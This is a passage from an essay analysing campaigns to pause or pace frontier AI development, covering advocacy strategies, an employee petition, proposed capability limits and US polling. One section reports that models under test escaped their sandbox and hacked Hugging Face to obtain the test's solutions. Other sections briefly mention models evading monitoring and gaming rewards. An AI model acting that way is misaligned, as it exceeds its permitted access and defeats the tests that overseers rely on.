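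One weakness of the comparison is that Athens and Sparta allied against an existing foreign army, while the United States and China would be allying against something that does not yet exist and that either of them might build. MIRI accepts that people could object that the threat is unclear, not external or impossible to defeat, and expects it to become clearer with time. The list also includes only alliances that formed, so it doesn't show how often rivals facing a common danger failed to unite.

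MIRI's approach differs from PauseAI's mainly in what it asks of supporters. PauseAI is building a lasting organisation, with chapters, training, shared messages and a code of conduct that every member signs. It also recruits through other issues, and its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses worries about employment to start a conversation about extinction. MIRI does not need its allies to join anything or to like one another. The Pro-Human AI Declaration asks for agreement on much more, if only in spirit, and someone who rejects several of its principles has little reason to sign.

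### Is it better to ask for less?

Three of the arguments for making a halt the demand are about tactics. The first is that a clear demand is easier to organise around. Volunteers can explain a pause in a sentence, and da Rui and Fournes doubt that anyone would march for a carefully hedged set of policies. Fournes adds that a precise demand is harder for opponents to capture, because supporters would notice if someone swapped it for something weaker. Some critics fear such a swap. They think the American railway industry came to control its regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, and predict that AI companies would likewise turn public anger into rules that protect themselves.

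The slogan "Pause AI" is clear, but it doesn't specify which systems must stop, for how long, or who checks, and a company could exploit any of those gaps. PauseAI leaves such details to policy organisations, so its protection against capture depends on how well others draft them. MIRI's draft agreement fills many of the gaps, but it is too detailed to serve as a protest slogan.

The word "pause" may also put people off. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, noted that the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes attributed this to the institute's money, of which it spent $17 million in 2024, and to prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who kept some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. The institute's statement also made a single demand, so the comparison is evidence against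 PauseAI as the messenger more than against single demands.

A second argument is that campaigners who ask for less give something up before bargaining begins. If they open with compulsory testing, they may have to settle for voluntary testing, whereas opening with a pause may make compulsory testing look like a reasonable compromise. Da Rui and Fournes offer one possible example. After their conference in Brussels, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through parliament, suggested extending the Act's code of practice towards conditional limits on development beyond certain capabilities. Da Rui and Fournes credit the conference for his suggestion, although he may have had other reasons.

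This argument assumes that the other side has to bargain. Unlike a shopkeeper who wants a sale and will answer a low offer, a minister can ignore a small campaign whose demand seems absurd. The CeSIA commenter supports something like a pause, yet thinks there are "much more palatable ways" to present it to policymakers. Bargaining also conflicts with MIRI's reasons for the ban. If MIRI is right about the danger, a ban is the minimum, and campaigners who treated it as an opening bid would signal that they didn't quite believe their own warning.

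The third argument is that moderate demands meet the same opposition as a pause, so asking for less gains little. The usual example is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing that much of the industry fought until the governor vetoed it in 2024. Later events weaken this argument. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called for more protection after AI agents had hacked companies. They think the danger has grown, but their laws passed, while no legislature has passed a pause.

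The argument works better for diplomacy. Trump told a summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Taken literally, that rules out global testing standards as well as a global ban, so a campaigner who softened the demand to please Trump would have gained nothing.

### "A pause is impossible"

PauseAI argues that pessimism about stopping the AI race helps keep it going. Many people who would like a pause don't ask for one because they assume that nobody can stop the race. Politicians then hear no demand, companies see no sign that their rivals will stop, and the race continues, which seems to prove the pessimists right. Da Rui and Fournes call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They think it is especially harmful between countries, since American warnings that China will win encourage China to speed up.

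Whether they are right depends on what each side wants. Suppose the United States and China both prefer a joint halt to a race, but prefer racing to stopping alone. Each will then stop if it is confident enough that the other will, but pessimism about the other can be enough to keep them racing. If one of them would rather win than have both stop, more trust makes things worse, because the surer it is that its rival will stop, the more it expects to gain by continuing. A movement can help to solve the first problem by changing what each country expects the other to do. Solving the second requires inspections and penalties, or a government that comes to fear superintelligence more than it wants to own it.

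In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the assumption that coordination is so hard. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are among those who warn of huge risks but say they are trapped in the race. They are rich, clever and well connected, and one of them has been a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. Grace suggests that if they agreed to pause together, they could probably win over the others they needed and work out how to police the deal. She also questions whether they would have trouble contacting China's leader.

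Events have partly supported her view. By September 2026 Amodei was arguing for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk said they agreed with his proposal, according to Business Today's *Strong chance that we could all die*. Individual companies have also shown that they can stop for a while. OpenAI paused training after its AI broke into Hugging Face, as Lazarus (2026) reported in *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath*, and Anthropic has delayed a model. But the companies did not stop together. Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable way" to coordinate the pace of releases, and those two conditions partly answer Grace. Competition law can make agreements between rivals risky, and a company that can't check on its competitors has to trust their word. A government could fix the legal problem fairly quickly, but verification is harder.

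The objection campaigners hear most often is about China. The protest group Stop The AI Race accepts this objection and demands a US–China treaty banning superintelligence. Enikos reported in *Stop The AI Race* that one of the group's marchers told AFP that OpenAI gets ahead if only Anthropic slows down, and China gets ahead if only the United States does. Coxon also wants any slowdown coordinated with China.

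The evidence on China's intentions is mixed. Chinese scientists have signed several international warnings, and in November Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate so that AI stays "under human control", according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Yet da Rui and Fournes themselves mention reports that Beijing was preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres. Xi's statement commits him to little, and a country can support human control while building as fast as it can. But China is not solely responsible for the lack of an agreement, since Trump rejected international rules at that summit. He also called the technology "almost completely good", which suggests he would not give up winning to avoid the risk.

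### Enforcing a halt, and keeping it up to date

Even willing governments would have to detect cheating. PauseAI cites the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as proof that countries can ban a technology. But industry found substitutes for CFCs, and no economy depended on blinding lasers. Frontier AI is far more valuable, so the temptation to cheat would be greater.

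Big training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to find than most secret projects. But better methods could let a developer do the same work with fewer chips, so a treaty that covered only hardware would weaken over time. MIRI would therefore restrict research on more capable AI as well. Anyone violating the treaty would have to hide the research and then the training run, which gives inspectors two chances to notice. The drawback is that governments would have to police what scientists study. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that some verification methods may not be feasible, but argued that such controls have precedents.

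A fixed demand can also go out of date. The 2023 letter's GPT-4 limit would now exclude models that people use every day, and a limit set today could be just as outdated by the time diplomats agreed on it. PauseAI is willing to replace the pause with a better measure, which protects it from defending an outdated policy. But if it switched, it would have to persuade thousands of volunteers to campaign for a different demand.

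The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, has proposed a demand that would stay relevant longer than a fixed technical limit. Its *New AI safety treaty paper out* explains that countries would agree in advance to pause when AI safety institutes judge that the risks, including loss of control, have become unacceptable. The institutes could adapt their judgement as the technology changes, but they would face enormous pressure, since declaring the risk unacceptable would halt a giant industry. If they hesitated, the pause might begin only after a company had built the system it was meant to prevent.

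## The case for asking for less than a pause

A treaty with an agreed trigger would still oblige countries to stop once the trigger was met. Many people who build frontier AI ask only for the means to slow development, and leave open whether anyone should use them. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the commentator Anton Leicht argued against mass campaigning because nobody yet knew which policies would make AI safe, and a popular movement would tie campaigners to the wrong ones.

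### A break-in and a petition

In July 2026 OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep both models off the internet. According to OpenAI's account, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might hold solutions to the test, and broke into its systems. Nolan reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own experiment.

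*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the worry behind it was older. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The main fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, perhaps faster than people can follow.

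The petition asks only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't name a law, a deadline or a level of capability at which anyone should slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, praises the drafters for separating preparation from action, because people who think a slowdown is premature can still want the tools for one.

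akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on the first day. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic supplied 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The list is strongest at the top. Dario Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition as companies, although OpenAI put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

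Most employees did not sign. According to a count quoted by thezvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic employees, 3.3% of OpenAI employees and 1.9% of Google DeepMind employees had signed by the evening of 28 July. Many of the others may not have heard of the petition yet, so the low percentages are poor evidence of opposition. But it would be wrong to describe the petition as the view of the whole workforce.

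### What the signers thought they were endorsing

Seventy signers left comments, which akrolsmir also copied. They agree on little beyond the request. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Francesca Surraco wanted binding regulation immediately, while Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new governance tools would not be excessive.

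They also differed on what slowing down would involve. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean moving effort into safety research without reducing research overall. Luke Bennett, also of Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", but Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a careless attempt could do more harm than good. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but said people would need much more clarity about what pacing meant.

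A government could therefore satisfy some signers with a policy that others would fight. But the signers all believe the option should exist, and that agreement has some value in itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly so that everyone would know that others saw a possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in both China and the United States saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

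Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the petition for "softpedaling". He compared the signers to engineers who disagree over whether a bridge has a small or a large chance of collapse, and begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi also preferred that wording, but thought many people would not have signed a petition with the word "stop" in it.

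That is probably right. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". In 2025, Dean Ball publicly argued against the superintelligence statement, which asked for more than the petition did. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he signed the petition, writing that it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down. The weaker request may not fully explain why he signed, since he had changed jobs and the break-in had just happened.

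### From tools to limits

Within four months, some of the signers were discussing actual limits. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

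NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes two principles that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed for the whole industry on 30 November. Developers would agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and would raise them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want limits even for a perfectly aligned system, because one far beyond human understanding could still slip out of human control.

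This idea is stronger than the petition's, since it implies that a company might have to stop. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

A limit also requires a way to measure models. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. He reports its logarithm, also called loss, which is lower when prediction is better. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Companies would promise not to go below an agreed score until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring their models, such as a successor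 to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems and completing tasks, and can make it much more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, illustrates this problem. The capability score is an internal Anthropic index, on which higher is better.

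| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also expects companies to game a loss limit or to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model internally to build the next one.

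Some problems would remain whatever scale was chosen. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores vary with the data and the way a developer divides text into pieces, so two companies' figures are hard to compare. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's numbers, because they come from its internal code. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, so companies could agree on a limit in that range and keep to it without knowing which abilities they had allowed.

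### Why don't they just stop?

Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki could train fewer models without Washington's permission. One reader of thezvi's post on the petition observed that open letters from employees work when they pressure the employees' own managers, as OpenAI's staff did to get Altman reinstated. The petition instead pressured a government that has little desire to hand decisions about AI to international bodies.

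The usual answer, that no company can slow down alone because less cautious rivals would overtake it, is false if taken literally. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic has delayed its next model. According to InfoCom, Anthropic told TechCrunch that its decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. Experts told Nolan that, because of the risk of being overtaken, the laboratories want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

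Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and signed the petition, gives a more careful version of the argument in a March 2026 essay. A company that is ahead can "burn" its lead by using the extra time to work on safety, but only until the lead runs out. It can also drop out of the race, but the danger from everyone still racing remains. A company may have good reasons to stop, but it can't make the rest of the world much safer for long by doing so.

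Even this is too lenient on the companies, because they help create the pressure they complain about. Amodei defends building frontier AI as a way to show rivals that responsible practices are possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, and so draws others into the race.

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, meaning that big companies want rules that shut out smaller rivals and freely downloadable models. In a SmarterX commentary, Paul Roetzer objects that this can't be the whole explanation because there is too much evidence of real fear inside the laboratories. He is probably right about the fear, but frightened people can also write rules that suit their employers. Some signers also worried about capture. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he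 opposes regulatory capture, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put AI in a few hands.

How justified the suspicion is depends on the rule, and the petition is compatible with both a cap on capability and a system of licences and audits. A cap would bind the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up, so a company seeking a monopoly would have little reason to want one. Expensive licences and audits that applied to every developer would do much more to protect the leaders.

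### Carlsmith's brakes

Carlsmith makes the fullest case for preparing to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", and he also covers the drawbacks. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios humanity will not have enough unless developers hold back. He says that someone who accepts that such scenarios exist but still rejects any restraint has a plan to die in them.

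Carlsmith doubts that competition makes restraint hopeless, and he uses invented numbers to show why. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you do better to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and your only gain is a future you like more if you survive. If extinction has zero value, holding back is better whenever you value the shared future at more than five ninths of the one you would lead. Each side's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do, which is the logic behind PauseAI's self-fulfilling prophecy. Carlsmith acknowledges that this argument fails for a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary.

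Even a delay that everyone cooperates with would lead to avoidable deaths if safe superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes. Carlsmith puts the ordinary death rate at about 0.75% a year and guesses that the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes is 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence removed both, another year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now compared with future generations. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

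This counts against a prohibition that lasts until scientists are nearly certain. Carlsmith's reasoning supports going ahead once an extra year of research removes less risk than the delay adds, even if some danger from AI remains. He prefers a series of checkpoints, each with standards that developers could realistically meet, to one long pause after which the race resumes as before.

Carlsmith's other worries are political. An international regime strong enough to restrain every developer could concentrate power dangerously, and a badly designed one could give authoritarian states an advantage or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation, and more so about international agreements. He thinks these drawbacks could in some circumstances outweigh the benefits of slowing down, which would make his position hard to reduce to a slogan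 but is a reason to develop the ability to slow down before deciding when to use it.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht thinks this difficulty is general. People join a movement for a specific demand and feel betrayed when its leaders change it, but useful AI policy has to keep changing because it depends on things like how good Chinese models are and which stage of training makes models more capable. By 2025, a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a limit of 10^25 FLOP on training, would have been asking for something unworkable. Kaplan's figures support him. A limit on loss of the kind someone might have campaigned for in 2023 would not have covered most of what reinforcement learning later added.

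He also objects that nobody can see whether such a movement is succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, and can move from seat belts to speed limits while pursuing the same goal. Extinction risk has no such count. Some apparent victories could even make matters worse. For example, a company might stop releasing its best models and use them only internally, where outsiders can't examine them.

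Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. He thinks arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to draw large protests, so organisers will have to appeal to anger about jobs, inequality or technology companies. Those issues are easier to campaign on, and the movement's demands would gradually shift towards them. A politician could then satisfy the movement with rules that did nothing about the most dangerous systems.

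Leicht's main objection is that the campaign could lose support it already has. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht attributes this partly to opposition that legislators believed was genuine, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. Legislators care about a few thousand callers because they take them as a sign of a much wider mood. If they learn that wealthy funders organised the callers, they may dismiss both the callers and the wider mood. Leicht also fears that protesters' excesses would damage the reputation of expert groups. This is one form of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals affect support for its moderates.

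He proposes narrow organisations, each speaking for one group about one problem. His model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with work on laws against sexual abuse imagery of children. Similar groups could represent workers on automation or artists on copyright. They would be harder to take over, and their mistakes would do less harm to others. Encode has since moved much closer to the central question. According to The Decoder, it helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, so some of the same people are behind both versions of asking for less.

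### Many small groups, or one large one

By 2026, employees of AI companies were about to become rich as their employers went public, and many would want to spend money on AI policy. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that only a handful of safety organisations in Washington could absorb this money, and that they mostly think alike. He was already frustrated that leading groups had attacked a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which he thought worth discussing.

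Leicht believes concentrated money also attracts concentrated opposition. In a Democratic primary in New York, a network of safety funds spent heavily to support Alex Bores, while the industry's Leading the Future spent heavily against him. Leicht puts the cost of supporting Bores at $19 million, and Bores lost. Leicht would prefer many separate groups that could make the case for safety to Republicans, Democrats, security hawks and critics of big technology companies, each in terms they already accept. These groups would sometimes fight one another, which he welcomes because nobody has yet shown which policy or message is best.

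He even tells donors who believe in a pause to fund groups that call for one. This differs from his 2025 advice that funders dissociate themselves from building a movement, although a group can lobby for a pause without being a mass movement.

PauseAI has replies to much of this. It would swap the pause for a better measure, and it expects a precise demand to be hard to capture. Its story of the legislator who agrees and does nothing also applies to Leicht's narrow groups, because a group with an excellent briefing may still have no voters behind it. Alex McCoy, who called Leicht's attitude "anti-politics", also thinks that safety campaigners need organised allies.

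Leicht uses the moratorium vote to show the value of support that nobody manufactured, but it also shows senators giving way to public pressure, which PauseAI and McCoy want to create. Leicht's claim that progress is invisible applies better to a movement for "AI safety" in general than to one for a pause, because people can see whether companies are still training larger models. He also said that the safety movement had no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, the single policy that united very different British voters in 2016, but a ban on superintelligence is at least as ambitious.

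Leicht has the stronger argument on capture and credibility. PauseAI's Australian chapter already attracts many people with other grievances, and Humans First already faces suspicion about its donors. He predicted both problems, though neither has destroyed the organisation concerned.

### Stepping stone or substitute

A government could grant the request in *Pacing the Frontier* without slowing AI development. It could pay for research into verification, hold an international meeting and say it had done what was asked. The request will have led to something stronger if someone sets in advance the point at which developers must stop, people outside the companies can check whether a developer has reached it, and the limit holds the first time it prevents a company from training a model it badly wants. The request will have replaced a stronger measure if companies raise the limit whenever a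 model comes close, or cite their voluntary promises as a reason to reject binding law.

The early signs are mildly encouraging. A week after the petition appeared, Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which is more than the petition asks for (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026). He also cited the models that had escaped their test environments, so he might have wanted such rules even without the petition. Amodei signed the petition in July and proposed legislation in November. According to thezvi, he presents his proposals as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

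All of this has required little sacrifice from the companies so far. Their delays were voluntary, and they chose the length. A much better test will come when a legislature votes on a limit that would stop one of their training runs, and the companies whose leaders signed the petition have to decide whether to lobby for or against it.

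## What the public supports when the question changes

A legislator facing such a vote could find poll results to support either side, sometimes in the same poll. In the survey behind the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63% of likely US voters chose a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but only 21% chose the same ban over compulsory safety standards.

### Three choices and the ranking they imply

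The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that polls Americans about AI policy, questioned 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. Three of its questions compared three policies, two at a time. *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. "No regulation" would put no requirements on developers and leave users responsible for anything illegal. "Regulatory guardrails" would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or from "evading human control". The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until more research had proved them safe.

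Despite its name, this ban is close to a pause, because it is temporary and stops development above a stated level.

| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Guardrails or the ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |
| The ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |

The remaining respondents were not sure. The majority preferred guardrails to both the ban and no regulation, and preferred the ban to no regulation. Democrats and Republicans ranked the three policies in the same order.

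Individual voters may rank the policies differently, but if the same people answered all three questions, the totals limit how many can. The 63% who chose the ban over no regulation and the 66% who chose guardrails over the ban add up to 129%, so at least 29% of voters must have done both. Their answers are consistent because the ban was their second choice. Anyone who liked the ban best would have picked it both times, so it was the favourite of at most 21%. By the same reasoning, guardrails were the favourite of between 44% and 66%.

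Most voters would halt more powerful AI rather than leave it unregulated, but most also prefer guardrails to a halt. Campaigners can truthfully cite the first finding and opponents the second, but either is misleading if they leave out the alternative voters were given. The institute interprets the ban's support as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That is right about most of the support, since two thirds of it disappeared once guardrails were offered. But a fifth of voters still wanted the ban, even though it would have immediately stopped the leading companies' main work.

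The wording probably raised support for the guardrails. Their description listed dangers they would prevent, while the ban's listed none. It also included keeping AI from evading human control, which developers can't yet guarantee. Voters were therefore choosing between a ban and guardrails that work, and some might have chosen differently if they had been told that the guardrails could fail.

Whether the ban ranks second also depends on what it would ban. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, asked about banning all further AI research, according to an article reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). Its respondents preferred regulation to the ban by 62% to 18%, much as the AI Policy Institute's respondents did. But when they had to choose between a ban and unregulated development, 30% favoured the ban and 34% favoured unregulated development. Voters seem much more willing to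 stop AI at its present level than to stop all work on it.

### Agreeing with a statement

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters whether they agreed with three statements about control. Of those polled, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off-switch, 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

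The last of these statements is close to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition, and its 82% support is far higher than the 21% who preferred the ban to guardrails. Part of the gap comes from the level of AI at which development would stop. AI "smarter than humans" may have sounded distant to many respondents, while the ban would have applied to the next model. The statement also described what companies should do without making anything illegal, and respondents had no alternative to choose instead.

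Agreement bias probably adds to the gap. People tend to agree with survey statements, especially when they haven't thought much about the subject, and thinking of a reason why a powerful machine should not have an off-switch takes some effort. The question about Congress makes disagreement harder still, because it states that there is "a serious risk of losing control" before asking whether Congress should deal with it.

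In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll on its own principles, 83% of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI (*AI Principles*, 2026). When the same respondents had to choose between a statement in favour of human control and one in favour of giving AI more independence for the sake of speed, 77% chose control and 11% chose independence. The second statement was not very appealing, so this is a rough check for agreement bias, but the result suggests that such bias accounts for only a small part of the support for human control.

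Support for a halt was weaker in that poll, even though respondents answered in the same format. While 69% strongly agreed that people need a way to shut down powerful AI, only 45% strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists and the public consent. Another 9% disagreed with the prohibition and 24% were unsure. Either campaigners or their opponents could still win over many of the unsure.

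### The same pattern with data centres

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Given a choice between allowing new data centres in their community with no rules for AI and banning new ones there, voters chose the ban by 57% to 21%. When the data centres came with guardrails on the AI inside them, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow them. Voters preferred guardrails to no rules by 73% to 6%.

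The ranking is the same as before, but the data-centre ban kept two thirds of its support when guardrails were offered, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one third. Among Democrats, the data-centre ban tied with guardrails at 44% each. This may be because the guardrails would do little about the local effects of a data centre. They covered safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, but not electricity or water. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a July poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 62% wanted to make data centres harder to build because they strain supplies and raise costs. Surprisingly, rules that wouldn't lower anyone's electricity bill still moved 19% of voters away from a ban. Some of these voters may have used the question to object to AI companies in general.

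Other pollsters also find data centres unpopular, though their figures vary with the question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and the rest were neutral. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which about two thirds opposed building more in the United States.

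### Asking about a pause by itself

Most polls on a pause offer no alternative policy, and most of these polls find majority support. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults in July and August 2025. The question described a proposal by "some experts" to temporarily pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. Two thirds of respondents were in favour, about half of them strongly.

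That autumn, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), states that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe and 73% wanted AI development to be slow and heavily regulated, so at least 37% supported both.

The newest poll on a specific proposal concerns the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely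 voters about the pause and the permanent ban. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Voters could only accept or reject the two measures together, so the poll doesn't show how much support each has on its own.

The earliest figures in the table come from 2023, when YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause on some kinds of AI research.

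| Poll | What it proposed | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | A pause on certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | A pause on AI research, in more neutral words | 51% | 25% |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | A pause until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | No superintelligence until scientists and the public consent | 69% | 9% |
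| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, instead of no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, instead of guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A pause until there are federal rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

In polls, support for a pause rose from 51% to 68% in three years, but question wording could account for about half of the rise, since Rethink Priorities and YouGov results differed by 7 to 10 points in the same year. Concern about superintelligence dates back to at least September 2023, when 63% of respondents in a poll reported in Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* said that regulation should actively prevent it.

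Two of the most popular proposals in the table, Verasight's and the Sanders–Casar bill, would end the pause once there were better rules. Someone who mainly wants rules can support such a pause as a way of getting them, and doesn't have to choose between the two as the AI Policy Institute's respondents did. PauseAI's charter also describes its demand this way. These polls are good evidence that voters would accept a pause as a step toward regulation, but much weaker evidence that they want AI to stay at its current level.

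A week after Data for Progress released its figures, YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News and found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). The two results are compatible, because people can support halting advanced AI without wanting to stop all AI. But the AI Policy Institute's three questions did not include slower development as an option, so they can't show how voters would rank it against guardrails or a ban.

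### When the cost is falling behind China

Opponents of both standards and pauses warn that China will overtake the United States. Voters care about this, but when pollsters make them choose, they usually put caution first. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI. When Fox News offered a similar choice in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters wanted careful development and 2 in 10 wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

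People can want the United States to beat China on AI and still consider that less important than keeping AI under human control. Most respondents to a September 2026 CBS News poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In an AP-NORC poll that month, about 8 in 10 adults called human control of AI a very or extremely important goal for the government, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In 2025, Swartz found that most voters wanted to keep the American lead and most also preferred stricter rules at home.

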